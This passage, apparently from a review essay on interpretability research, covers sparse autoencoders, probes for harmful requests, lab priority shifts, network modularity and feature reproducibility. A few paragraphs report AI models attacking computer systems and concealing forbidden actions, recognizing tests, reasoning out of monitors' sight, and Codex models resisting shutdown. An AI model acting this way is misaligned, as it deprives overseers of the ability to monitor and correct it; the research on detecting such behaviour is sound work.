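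The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of request and 0.999 on new kinds. AUROC is the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. A detector that used a single dictionary entry couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 entries, it did well on familiar requests but distinctly worse on new ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

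The autoencoders had also lost relevant information, though this mattered mainly for new requests. A linear probe trained on the reconstructed activations scored about 0.002 lower than one trained on the originals when the requests were familiar, but 0.048 lower when they were new.

The comparison was slightly unfair to the dictionaries. One of the entries that best separated the two groups responded to question marks. It separated them because only the harmless training requests contained questions. Smith and colleagues removed such clues from the data, which presumably helped the linear probe as well. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods were about as good at exposing problems of this kind.

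The result's implications for decomposition are less clear. The model may not build harmful intent out of a few basic concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would fail this test. Or the concepts may exist and the autoencoders missed them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) removed this ambiguity by using artificial data with known features, so any failure to recover them was due to the autoencoders. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation.

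DeepMind's team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority but kept them for exploration. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues also favour using them for exploration. They argue that the negative results come from attempts to act on concepts researchers already had in mind, and that autoencoders are much better at finding concepts nobody thought to look for.

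### Urgency and doubt at DeepMind

Some of DeepMind's reasons for the change would hold even if every network could be fully decomposed. Nanda and colleagues want their work to pay off within about ten years. They also consider artificial general intelligence within two to five years likely enough to favour research that would help by then. Language models had also started to do things that earlier models hardly did, such as recognizing when they were being tested, so there was more worth studying directly.

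Their other reasons are doubts about decomposition itself:

- Features overlap, possibly across several layers at once.
- Dictionaries leave an error that shows no sign of disappearing. Larger dictionaries find new concepts in what smaller ones left over, so interference alone doesn't explain the error.
- When an experimenter ablates one part, other parts may compensate, which hides what the first part normally does.
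- A model that writes long chains of reasoning and uses tools runs many times, with random choices along the way, so an account of one run explains only a small piece of its behaviour.
- Networks designed to be readable show no sign of becoming cheap enough to replace the most capable models.

The point about repeated runs doesn't apply to an image classifier, which processes each picture once and makes no random choices. The amount of work required also matters less, because InceptionV1 is tiny by current standards. A classifier is therefore a good test of whether full decomposition is possible, but success there wouldn't show that it is practical for the systems DeepMind cares about.

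Nanda and colleagues suspect that networks have some readable structure, which accounts for the main influences on their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. They think interpretability has succeeded with the readable structure and made little progress on the tail, though this is their overall impression of the field rather than a measurement. They can't rule out that full reverse-engineering would work with more time, and they want it to continue as one bet among several. But Nanda himself thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead, according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him.

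### Anthropic's change of priorities

*Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) presented the Anthropic team's research as a foundation for the field, with superposition as the main problem to solve first. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the team's earlier long-term agenda as fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable components and explaining how these interact.

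On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. It now favours work that is likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. In much of this work, the team tries to detect misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't put into words, or to trace unwanted behaviour to its causes. The team still does basic research on how models think and generalize, at several levels of abstraction.

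Lindsey's explanation starts with what safety researchers need now. Claude models and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so. A model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to that thinking. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

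These reasons are about urgency, and they would apply just as much if a full decomposition were certain to arrive in ten years. They also weaken one part of DeepMind's case, because researchers solved the Gemini shutdown puzzle by reading what the model wrote. If that method stops working, researchers will have to look inside models more often, though not necessarily at everything in them.

The Jacobian lens is a way to inspect a network without decomposing it into parts. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over many positions in text to produce one matrix per layer, which translates activations into words for the concepts they represent. Some positions are so noisy that they spoil the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that groups similar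 activations, computes a separate table for each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. In their preliminary tests, it more reliably revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. Either lens can show that a concept is present in a layer, but it doesn't identify the neurons or weights that put it there.

### Whether a network can be compressed into an explanation

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, object to full decomposition on principle. They regard neural networks as complex systems, in which huge numbers of components interact through many weak connections. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking molecules, and psychologists don't explain a decision neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott expect that AI researchers will also have to work at a higher level, by studying patterns of activity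 spread across many neurons.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's main argument is about size. The weights of the most advanced models take up terabytes, while a person can work comfortably with about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. An explanation would therefore have to be more than a billion times smaller than the model. If that were possible, they argue, the model itself could probably be far smaller. They quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton on a network that detects pedestrians. If there were simple rules for doing this, Hinton said, "it would have been a solved problem ages ago". A summary could keep the general patterns and drop the exceptions, but Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that the danger is often in the unusual cases.

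This argument is strong against a one-paragraph explanation of a classifier, but weaker against the kind Flint had in mind, which can be very long if a reader needs only a little of it at a time. Describing each of InceptionV1's 10,000 neurons in ten words would take 100,000 words, about the length of a book, and describing their connections would take more. Engineers routinely work with longer manuals. But a manual is only useful if its chapters can be read separately, so the argument depends on whether networks have parts with weak or simple connections between them.

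A reader of Leo Gao's essay in defence of full understanding (discussed below) takes the objection further, arguing that even a perfect answer to one question about a network requires the details of the whole network, because someone has to show that no hidden structure elsewhere would change the answer. They could rule out most of the network quickly if it were nearly decomposable, but not if it were tangled.

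*The limited upside of interpretability* makes a related argument about AI systems that act in the world. Running such a system may be the quickest way to find out what it will do, because its internal details offer no shortcut. This matters less for an image classifier, which takes a fraction of a second to run on a picture. The difficulty there is knowing which pictures to try.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also think the field's returns have been "roughly nonexistent". In one case, researchers set layers of an image network to random values and found that some saliency maps barely changed, so those maps couldn't have been showing what the network had learned. In another, DeepMind spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter language model that handled one task, and the explanation held up less well when the format of the task changed slightly. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability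 research* cites successes in response, including two from image recognition. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus found a state-of-the-art ImageNet classifier by using a new method of tracing a network's outputs, and more recently the discovery of "register tokens" improved vision transformers. These cases show that looking inside networks has achieved something, but they don't support full decomposition in particular, because a partial finding was enough each time.

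Hendrycks and Hiscott don't say what would change their minds. Judging by their argument, it would be strong evidence against them if someone wrote a description of a pedestrian detector that people could use and that also predicted the detector's mistakes on unusual pictures.

### The case for still wanting full understanding

Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) responded to this shift within days of DeepMind's announcement. Gao, who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, compares using partial tools to fixing broken software by changing settings until it runs again. The fix may work, but whoever made it doesn't know why, so they can't tell when it will stop working. Someone who understands the program can better predict which changes would break the fix. Gao expects future AI systems to look very different from current ones, which would make this kind of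 failure more likely.

The shutdown experiment is a small example. The clearer instruction always worked on Gemini, but Nanda and colleagues mention that Palisade, a research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown despite it. Nanda's team can only guess why, because they don't have access to those models.

The bird classifier that learned to use compression marks shows the same weakness. A linear probe could have detected the marks, but only if someone had suspected them and collected pictures with and without them. A complete account of the network would have included whatever responded to the marks, whether or not anyone was looking for it. Defenders of partial methods can point out that an incomplete dictionary exposed the question marks in DeepMind's data, which no one had suspected. But Gao wants assurance that everything has been exposed,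 and the dictionary didn't provide that.

Gao also argues that progress toward full understanding can be measured. Researchers can replace a network's activations with values predicted from their explanations, or scramble everything an explanation treats as irrelevant, and see how much performance drops. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so Gao recommends starting with weaker tests and tightening them. As evidence of progress, Gao compares a 2022 circuit, which contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, with recent circuits that explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity using about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that some of this improvement comes from choosing an easier network, since the newer circuits came from models trained to be sparse and the older one came from an ordinary model.

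Nanda and colleagues prefer to measure progress by practical tasks. The essay *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that this rewards any method that beats the simplest rival, even if it produces no understanding. Nanda and colleagues recognize a version of this danger. A lie detector that catches only open admissions could score perfectly on a test but miss any model that lies strategically. They propose choosing tasks that require understanding, as in a study where some researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and others, who didn't know the goal, tried to discover it.

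Tasks like that also indicate what would count against each side. Nanda and colleagues say they would be delighted if ambitious reverse-engineering produced a complicated method that verifiably worked on an important problem. If such a method found hidden goals that probes and prompts had missed, it would undermine their claim that simpler methods are the better investment. Gao concedes that full understanding "might not even be possible" but doesn't say when researchers should give up. The nearest goal Gao mentions is a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model. If the strictest tests still gave zero for models that small after years of work, the programme would be hard to defend.

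Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers are still trying to reverse-engineer networks. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed acquiring or working with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in the research of Cammarata, who is optimistic about readable neurons.

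## Do trained networks divide into modules on their own?

Hendrycks and Hiscott's case against full decomposition would be much weaker if trained networks already divided into weakly connected parts. Flint expected they wouldn't, while Ngo expected them to be fairly modular. Researchers have since measured this on ordinary trained networks, first from the weights alone and then by switching off groups of neurons or weights.

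### Finding clusters in the weights

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Filan, Casper and colleagues treat a network as a graph. Each neuron is a node, and the strength of the link between two neurons is the absolute value of the weight between them. In an image classifier, each channel is a node, and the strength of a link is the sum of the absolute values in the small grid of weights that connects two channels. They ask whether the nodes fall into groups with strong links inside each group and weak links between groups, which is the same question Simon asked about his building.

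The normalized cut, or n-cut, scores a division into groups $X_1, \dots, X_k$:

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\text{strength of the links leaving } X_i}{\text{total strength of the links at each node of } X_i}$$

A low n-cut means a clean division. Suppose six nodes form two triangles with links of strength 1, and one link of strength 0.1 joins the triangles. Each triangle has three internal links, which count twice because each has two ends, so its total is 6 + 0.1 = 6.1. Only 0.1 of this leaves the triangle, so the n-cut is 2 × 0.1/6.1 = 0.03. Now suppose all six nodes link to one another with strength 1. Each node has five links, so three nodes have a total of 15. Nine links cross between the two halves, so the n-cut is 2 × 9/15 = 1.2.

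If we pick a group at random and then pick one of its link ends, favoring stronger links, the n-cut divided by the number of groups is the chance that the link leads out of the group. That chance is 1.6% for the triangles and 60% for the fully linked nodes.

A network has far too many possible divisions to try them all, so Filan and colleagues use spectral clustering, which finds a good one approximately. It gives every node $i$ a number $u_i$ so that strongly linked nodes get similar numbers, by making

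$$\frac{\sum_{i<j} A_{ij}(u_i-u_j)^2}{\sum_i d_i u_i^2}$$

small, where $A_{ij}$ is the strength of a link and $d_i$ is the total strength of the links at node $i$. Giving every node the same number would make this zero but separate nothing. The next-best solution for the two triangles is about 1, 1 and 0.94 for one triangle and −1, −1 and −0.94 for the other, with the smaller values at the two nodes that the weak link joins. For 12 groups the algorithm computes 12 such lists and groups the nodes whose numbers are similar in all of them.

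### Trained weights and shuffled weights

Any uneven set of weights will show some clusters. Filan and colleagues therefore randomly shuffled the weights within each layer and clustered the result, 50 times for small networks and 100 times for large ones. Shuffling changes only the positions of the weights, not their values or the network's design.

They also tested training with dropout, which switches off random neurons at each step, and with pruning, which here removed the smallest 90% of the weights. The table gives some of their results for 12 groups. MNIST contains handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten categories, and VGG and ResNet are families of image classifiers.

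| Network | N-cut, trained | N-cut, shuffled (average) | Chance that a link leaves its group, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 10.02 | 10.17 | 84% |
| The same, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 74% |
| The same, pruned, with dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 70% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, with dropout | 8.84 | 8.28 | 74% |
| The same, pruned | 6.34 | 7.98 | 53% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 7.80 | 8.21 | 65% |
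| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 7.90 | 8.51 | 66% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 4.13 | 4.19 | 34% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 2.91 | 2.94 | 24% |

All six ImageNet classifiers tested were more clusterable than at least 99 of their 100 shuffled copies. That is strong evidence of a difference, but the difference can be tiny. ResNet-50 scored about 60 standard deviations below the average of its shuffled copies, yet the chance that a link leaves its group was only half a percentage point lower than in those copies. Inception-V3, a successor of InceptionV1, looks by far the most modular, but its shuffled copies look almost as modular. Its low score comes almost entirely from its branched design rather than from training.

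The smaller networks gave mixed results. Fully connected ones were reliably more clusterable than their shuffled copies, unless training also penalized the size of the weights. Small convolutional networks mostly weren't, even after pruning. The VGG network for CIFAR-10 was more clusterable than all its shuffled copies in all five runs with both dropout and pruning, but in none with only one of them. Filan and colleagues tried pruning because it resembles the penalty on connections in the evolutionary simulations, but few people prune the classifiers they use.

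The result also depends on the number of groups. The pruned, fully connected networks were again more clusterable than their shuffled versions with four, seven or ten groups, but none of 40 networks was with two groups, so whatever structure they have isn't a division into two halves.

The n-cut also depends on how the weights are scaled, even when the scaling doesn't affect what the network computes. If we multiply all the weights into a ReLU neuron by ten, along with its threshold, and divide all the weights out of it by ten, the network's outputs stay the same. But the links into the neuron become a hundred times stronger relative to the links out of it, and the best division may change. Filan and colleagues corrected for this when they trained networks to be clusterable, but not in the measurements above.

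One of their control experiments gives a reason not to assume that a cluster has a describable job. They trained networks on 3,000 images of random noise with random labels. The ten networks trained without dropout memorized all the labels, and all ten became more clusterable than their shuffled versions, by about as much as networks trained on real digits. When there were too many noise images to memorize, the networks were no more clusterable than their shuffled versions. So clusterability comes with learning and isn't a side effect of gradient descent alone. But random noise contains no features such as wheels or fur, so a cluster in one of the memorizing networks is unlikely to have a job that anyone could describe briefly.

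### Whether the clusters have jobs

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, found that structural modules did not in general guarantee specialized functions in toy networks whose connections they could control. Specialization appeared only when the features of the environment were meaningfully separable, and mostly when the network was short of resources. Structure and function can also develop at different times. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) reports that in recurrent networks trained to keep functions apart, the activity separated within about 300 training steps and the connections followed more slowly.

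For image classifiers the most systematic test is by Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*. They clustered neurons either by weights or by how closely their activations rise and fall together, then split each cluster by layer. They compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer, and asked two things:

- *Importance*: how much does accuracy fall when the whole group is switched off?
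- *Coherence*: do the neurons in the group respond to the same thing? One measure is how strongly a single synthetic image can excite all of them together. Another is how unevenly switching off the group damages the different categories.

In VGG-16, switching off a typical group did roughly 15% to 50% more damage than switching off a random one, depending on how Hod and colleagues formed the groups. In ResNet-18, the typical group was slightly less important than a random one, although unusually many individual groups were very important. A single image could excite a typical group in VGG-16 or VGG-19 about 10% to 20% more strongly than a random group.

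The test by category gave the opposite result. Switching off a cluster in VGG-16 spread the damage more evenly over the thousand categories than switching off a random group did. This may be because the clusters handle features like fur or edges, which many categories share. If so, it would be a mistake to search for a "beagle module". But these tests can't show what a group does. Hod and colleagues recommend using them to pick out groups that deserve a closer look.

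### Starting from the job

A researcher can also choose a job first and then look for the weights that do it. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) do this by freezing a trained network and learning a mask over its weights. They give every weight a probability of being kept, then train these probabilities on the chosen job, with a penalty for keeping weights. After training, each weight is either kept unchanged or deleted, and the kept weights are the module for that job. The method masks weights rather than neurons because two jobs can share a neuron while using different weights.

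One of their networks had to add two pairs of numbers, $a+b$ and $c+d$, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. They gave it only one pair at a time, so one adder would have been enough, but the network learned addition twice. When they deleted the weights needed for the first pair, accuracy fell from 100% to 20% on that pair but only to 94% on the second. To check that the masks could detect sharing, they edited a network by hand so that both pairs could use the same hidden layers, and the masks then overlapped almost completely.

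The network separates the jobs but duplicates addition, which a programmer would call bad design. Anyone taking the network apart has to explain addition twice, and may not notice that the two explanations are the same.

For image classification, Csordás and colleagues trained one mask on all ten categories of CIFAR-10 and then ten more, each with one category left out. Weights that are in the full mask but not in the mask trained without airplanes, for example, are needed only for airplanes. Deleting the weights exclusive to a category reduced accuracy on that category by 40% to 60% in a simple convolutional network and by nearly 100% in a 110-layer ResNet, with little loss on the other categories. Without the airplane weights, the network tended to label airplanes as birds or ships, which also appear against blue backgrounds. Dropout made the networks depend more on such exclusive weights,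 which is consistent with its effect on clusterability.

This seems to contradict Hod and colleagues, who found no groups devoted to a category. Both can be right, because a neuron that detects wings may help recognize both birds and airplanes while some of its weights matter for only one of them. The masks may also overstate how many weights are specific to a category. When the training pictures include no airplanes, "airplane" is never the right answer, so deleting whatever supports that answer can only reduce the loss. The search therefore favours deletions that destroy the ability to recognize airplanes, rather than just dropping idle weights. Csordás and colleagues prevented the simplest of these deletions by exempting the category's weights in the last layer, but the search can still delete weights in earlier layers that support the answer.

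*Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) added a control for what such a search can create. It trained ResNet-50 networks to pick the odd one out of four pictures. In one task, three pictures showed one shape inside another and touching it, and the fourth broke this rule. A network could learn "inside" and "touching" as separate subtasks or as one combined pattern. If it learned them separately, a mask trained for "inside" should leave a network that handles "inside" and fails on "touching", and deleting the same weights from the full network should do the reverse.

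The results mostly went in the predicted direction. In networks trained on a rule that combined number and touching, "touching" had a small separate subnetwork and "number" was spread more widely. Lepori and colleagues repeated the search on untrained networks with random weights, and three of their original results, including the one for "number", were not significantly different from the results on the untrained networks. Choosing which of millions of weights to keep is a kind of training, so a search can build a subnetwork that the original network never used, as Drori's nonsensical circuit also showed. The results that passed this control are better evidence than the CIFAR-10 masks, though they come from a far simpler problem than ImageNet. The researchers also had to name the subtasks in advance, which nobody can do for a whole classifier.

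Researchers can more easily measure how strongly a network's functions separate without extra pressure when they know what the functions are. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, trained small networks to compute five arithmetic rules, such as $a+b$ and $ab$, from the same inputs. They scored each layer of weights by how far its important weights served a single rule. Under ordinary training, the median scores in the three hidden layers were 0.28, 0.38 and 0.28. With a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, the third layer's score rose to 0.88, while the first layer stayed mostly shared between rules. A penalty on squared weights had a much smaller effect.

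### Branches in image networks

Some classifiers are designed with internal boundaries. AlexNet, the 2012 network that made this approach to image recognition famous, has two branches in its first two layers that can't exchange information, because its designers had to split it across two processors. They noticed that one branch developed mostly black-and-white edge detectors and the other mostly colour detectors.

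*Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) found the same kind of sorting deeper in InceptionV1, where most layers have four parallel branches. In one early layer, the branch with five-by-five filters has 32 of the 256 neurons, including all nine that distinguish black-and-white from colour. In the next layer, the corresponding branch has 96 of the 480 neurons, including all 30 related to curves, such as those that detect curves, circles and spirals. If neurons were assigned to branches at random, the probability would be below one in 10⁸ for the first result and below one in 10²⁰ for the second.

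Voss and colleagues suspect a feedback loop. Once the early part of a branch happens to have some useful ingredients for curves, the later part does best by building curves, which makes more such ingredients useful. Another possible explanation is that large filters suit curves better, but the two layers work at the same scale and contain similar features, and the first of these branches has no curve detectors and the second has no colour detectors.

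"Branch Specialization" also suggests that the branches reveal a division that exists without them. The split between colour and black-and-white returns when AlexNet is retrained, and it appears in other designs and on other collections of photographs. In the first two layers of InceptionV1, which have no branches, the largest source of variation in which neurons connect to which also separates colour from black-and-white. This is some of the best evidence for modules that nobody designed, although it concerns only those two layers. In AlexNet's later layers, the paper reports at most dozens of small clusters, which were hard to distinguish from noise.

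The curve branch is the closest thing so far to a module containing the curve detectors, but it isn't dedicated to curves. Its 30 curve-related neurons make up less than a third of it, and the rest include detectors for boundaries, eyes and fur. The next layer also takes input from all four branches, so the separation lasts only one step. Using sparse autoencoders, Gorton found many features spread over several branches, but Bozoukov has since found examples of specialized branches in five later layers, with similar features in branches of the same filter size from layer to layer.

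### Modules made of directions

If features are directions, as the superposition view holds, then modules may be groups of directions that sorting neurons cannot reveal. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) tested this in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, using vision networks and pictures of the same scenes in many artistic styles. They looked for one part of a layer's activations that represents the scene (content) and another that represents the style. They formed these parts by sorting neurons into groups, by rotating the axes first, or by applying a constrained reversible linear map.

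To score the result, they found each picture's 99 nearest neighbours in each part. A ratio of 16 for style means that neighbours in the style part were 16 times as likely to share the picture's style as neighbours in the content part. These are the ratios for Swin-Base, a vision transformer:

| How the parts were formed | Ratio for style | Ratio for content |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting neurons | 1.1 | 1.0 |
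| Rotation | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| General linear map | 16.1 | 5.3 |

Several other designs showed the same pattern, but in ResNets, style information was hard to separate with any of the three methods. So a graph whose nodes are neurons can miss a division, and the clusterability scores may underestimate how modular these networks are.

The vision results show that content and style can be read separately, but not that the network computes or uses them separately, because Saha and colleagues didn't remove either part and measure which abilities the classifier lost. They did run that test on small recurrent networks, which process their input step by step. In one type, removing groups of directions damaged one task and spared the other, but no grouping of neurons allowed this. Someone still has to choose which two functions to separate, and most of a layer's contents may belong to neither.

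### Experts in language models

Mixture-of-experts language models are a large-scale test of whether a boundary is enough to produce a module. Their designers fix the boundaries of the experts, and training determines which tokens each expert gets. The name suggests that one expert handles biology and another law.

*RouterInterp* (2026) found that experts receive text from each source at close to that source's overall rate. Dedicated experts would receive almost no text from most sources and far more than the overall rate from a few. The paper proposes instead that each expert covers a scattered collection of very narrow topics. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) goes further and describes a "standing committee" of experts that stays the same across domains.

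*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) argues that experts do specialize, but in precise tasks, such as handling patent and legal citations. This is compatible with the weak preference for broad subjects, because one expert could perform several unrelated precise tasks. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) finds neurons for different domains within the same expert, although some experts have a disproportionate share of neurons for one domain.

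Languages separate more clearly in some models than in others. In *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026), 56.2% of the experts in a Qwen model preferred Hebrew or English, compared with about a quarter in a Nemotron model. The threshold for a preference was only 0.1 on an index of relative difference, so many of these experts may still handle both languages. Experts have clearly defined boundaries, but an expert can still lack a function that can be described in one sentence.

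### Why a detectable cluster is not yet a crisp subsystem

Ordinary training produces some modularity, which counts against the strongest form of Flint's claim. In most large classifiers, this modularity is weak when measured by neurons and weights, though it is stronger in a few places, such as the early split between colour and black-and-white. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that artificial networks have no metabolism, so a need to save energy can't explain any modules in them. The experiments with pruning and sparsity suggest that a similar pressure to economize would still make the modules much more distinct.

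Being more clusterable than a shuffled network is a low standard if the goal is to understand each part separately. In VGG-16, about 65% of the link strength at a typical cluster leads outside it, whereas Simon's rooms exchange little heat. This might not matter if what passed between clusters were simple, as it is between Parnas's modules, but the n-cut measures only the strength of the links. Some of those links may also be interference weights, which would make a network with clean parts look tangled.

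A crisp subsystem also needs both a boundary and a known job, and each method supplies only one of them. Clustering gives a boundary, which changes with the chosen number of groups, but leaves the job unknown. Masking starts from a job and finds scattered weights that may do other things as well. For a cluster in VGG-16 to qualify as a crisp subsystem, someone would have to describe what it does, use that description to predict its activations on new images, and show that the rest of the classifier works as before when the predictions replace the cluster. None of these studies attempted this.

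## Do different methods and training runs find the same parts?

Clusters in a network's weights change with the number of groups a researcher chooses, and the pieces that VPD finds change with the random seed. If many decompositions fit a classifier equally well, someone who finds a part that responds to fur in one of them can't yet say that the classifier has such a part, because it may be an artifact of the method. The problem resembles Rudin's Rashomon sets, in which many models fit one dataset about equally well, except that here many decompositions fit one model.

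### Where the axes come from

Suppose one step of a network computes $h = Ax$, the next computes $y = Bh$, and nothing happens in between. Let $R$ be a rotation, a matrix that turns every arrow by the same angle. Then

$$y = BAx = (BR^{-1})(RA)x,$$

so a network with the weights $RA$ and $BR^{-1}$ gives the same output for every picture. If the two neurons in the middle originally carried "fur" and "wheels", a turn of 45 degrees makes them carry (fur − wheels)/√2 and (fur + wheels)/√2. One network has two clean neurons and the other has two mixed ones, but no test of inputs and outputs can tell them apart. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes the same point about circuits in general. An account of a circuit stays faithful if someone changes the coordinates of an intermediate step and adjusts the functions around it to match.

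When a nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, we can no longer rotate the activations freely without changing what the network computes. For example, ReLU turns the activations (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). We can still reorder the neurons, or rescale the weights into and out of each one so that the changes cancel, but neither change mixes two neurons.

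The neurons' own axes are thus special to the computation, so we have reason to expect features to line up with them, though they may not. This applies throughout InceptionV1, where ReLU follows every convolution. It doesn't apply to a transformer's residual stream, which has no such step. Apart from complications with normalization, we could rotate the whole stream and adjust the matrices around it without changing any output. Researchers therefore need some other criterion for choosing directions in the stream, and sparse autoencoders use sparsity. People can test whether sparsity determines a single set of directions by running the same method twice.

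### The same data with different seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both had 32,768 dictionary entries and saw the same eight billion tokens in the same order. Only the random starting weights differed. An algorithm paired each entry in one dictionary with an entry in the other to maximize average similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. Paulo and Belrose counted an entry as shared if both pairings matched it to the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

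Only 42% of the entries were shared, even though the threshold was lenient. A similarity of 0.7 allows an angle of about 46 degrees between two matched entries. With nine seeds, about 35% of the entries in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight dictionaries. In a dictionary of 131,000 entries for the larger model Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared between two seeds.

Some of the unshared entries were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, but the other dictionary had nothing similar. A second run may therefore not find an entry even if it is readable. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and more active entries reduced it. Autoencoders trained with the older sparsity penalty overlapped more than top-k ones, and earlier studies of small dictionaries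 trained with that penalty had found over 90% agreement.

A later study suggests that much of the disagreement has little effect on the model. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2's residual stream. On average, a dictionary entry reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most entries reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group almost never did, and few were in between. The 75% figure isn't directly comparable with the 42%, because these dictionaries were half the size and only the decoder directions had to match.

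The unstable entries were active less often than the stable ones, and their descriptions more often referred to word fragments. To compensate for the difference in activity, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable entries as stable ones. Removing the unstable entries still damaged the model's predictions much less.

They also found that unstable entries from different runs tend to lie in the same region of the activation space, even when the individual directions differ. Suppose one dictionary has three entries at right angles, and an entry in another dictionary is an equal mix of all three. Its similarity to each is 1/√3 ≈ 0.58, so it counts as unmatched, although the three entries together can describe it exactly. This is the rotation problem again, confined to part of the space. But by one measure of effective size, the unstable entries spread over about 60% of the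 layer's dimensions, so two runs can share a region and still have very different entries.

*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of entries were stable when 64 could be active at once, 56% when 128 could, and almost none when 256 could. The choice of that number therefore partly determines how reproducible the parts are. Six statistics from a single run predicted fairly well which entries would reappear, with an AUROC of 0.869, compared with 0.610 for how often an entry is active. A researcher with only one run could use such a score to decide which entries to distrust.

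### Dictionaries of different sizes

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether a large enough dictionary would find a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of pieces that don't divide further. To compare dictionaries of different sizes, they added entries from a larger one to a smaller one. If the smaller dictionary then rebuilt the activations better, the new entry carried information that the smaller dictionary had been missing. If it did worse, the entry repeated something already there, so they swapped it in for its counterparts in the smaller dictionary instead.

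"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" compared GPT-2 feature dictionaries ranging from 768 to 98,304 entries. Some entries in the larger dictionaries carried information that the smaller ones lacked, so the smaller ones were incomplete. Other entries carried much the same information as entries in the smaller dictionaries. But some resembled several entries in a smaller dictionary at once, which feature splitting doesn't explain, because in feature splitting a single entry divides into several more specific ones.

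Leask and colleagues illustrate this with coloured shapes. A small dictionary might have three entries for colours and three for shapes, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A nine-entry dictionary could give each combination its own entry and describe the blue square with just one. The sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary, though its entries add no information. To look for such combinations, they trained another autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary. It broke an entry for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others.

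"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" concludes that the choice of dictionary size is subjective and should depend on the task. For example, a dictionary can describe shapes that come in three colours and three forms with six entries, one for each colour and form, or with nine, one for each combination. Both descriptions are accurate, but they imply different ways the network might use the shapes. If a later neuron reads colour and ignores form, the six entries describe its input more simply, and if it responds only to blue squares, the nine do. The network's connections could therefore favour one dictionary even when its activations favour neither.

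### Many circuits in one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) chose a network small enough that they could check every possible circuit. It computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They deleted every possible combination of neurons and connections and found 85 circuits that still gave all the right answers. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to read every neuron as a logic gate consistent with its activations, and found about 536 on average.

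Some of this variety is trivial, because adding a harmless connection to a working circuit gives another working circuit. The different interpretations are harder to dismiss, because they describe different procedures. For example, a network can compute XOR as "either, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Méloux and colleagues started from two candidate procedures and searched the network for places that behaved like either one. They found perfect matches for both, 159 in total.

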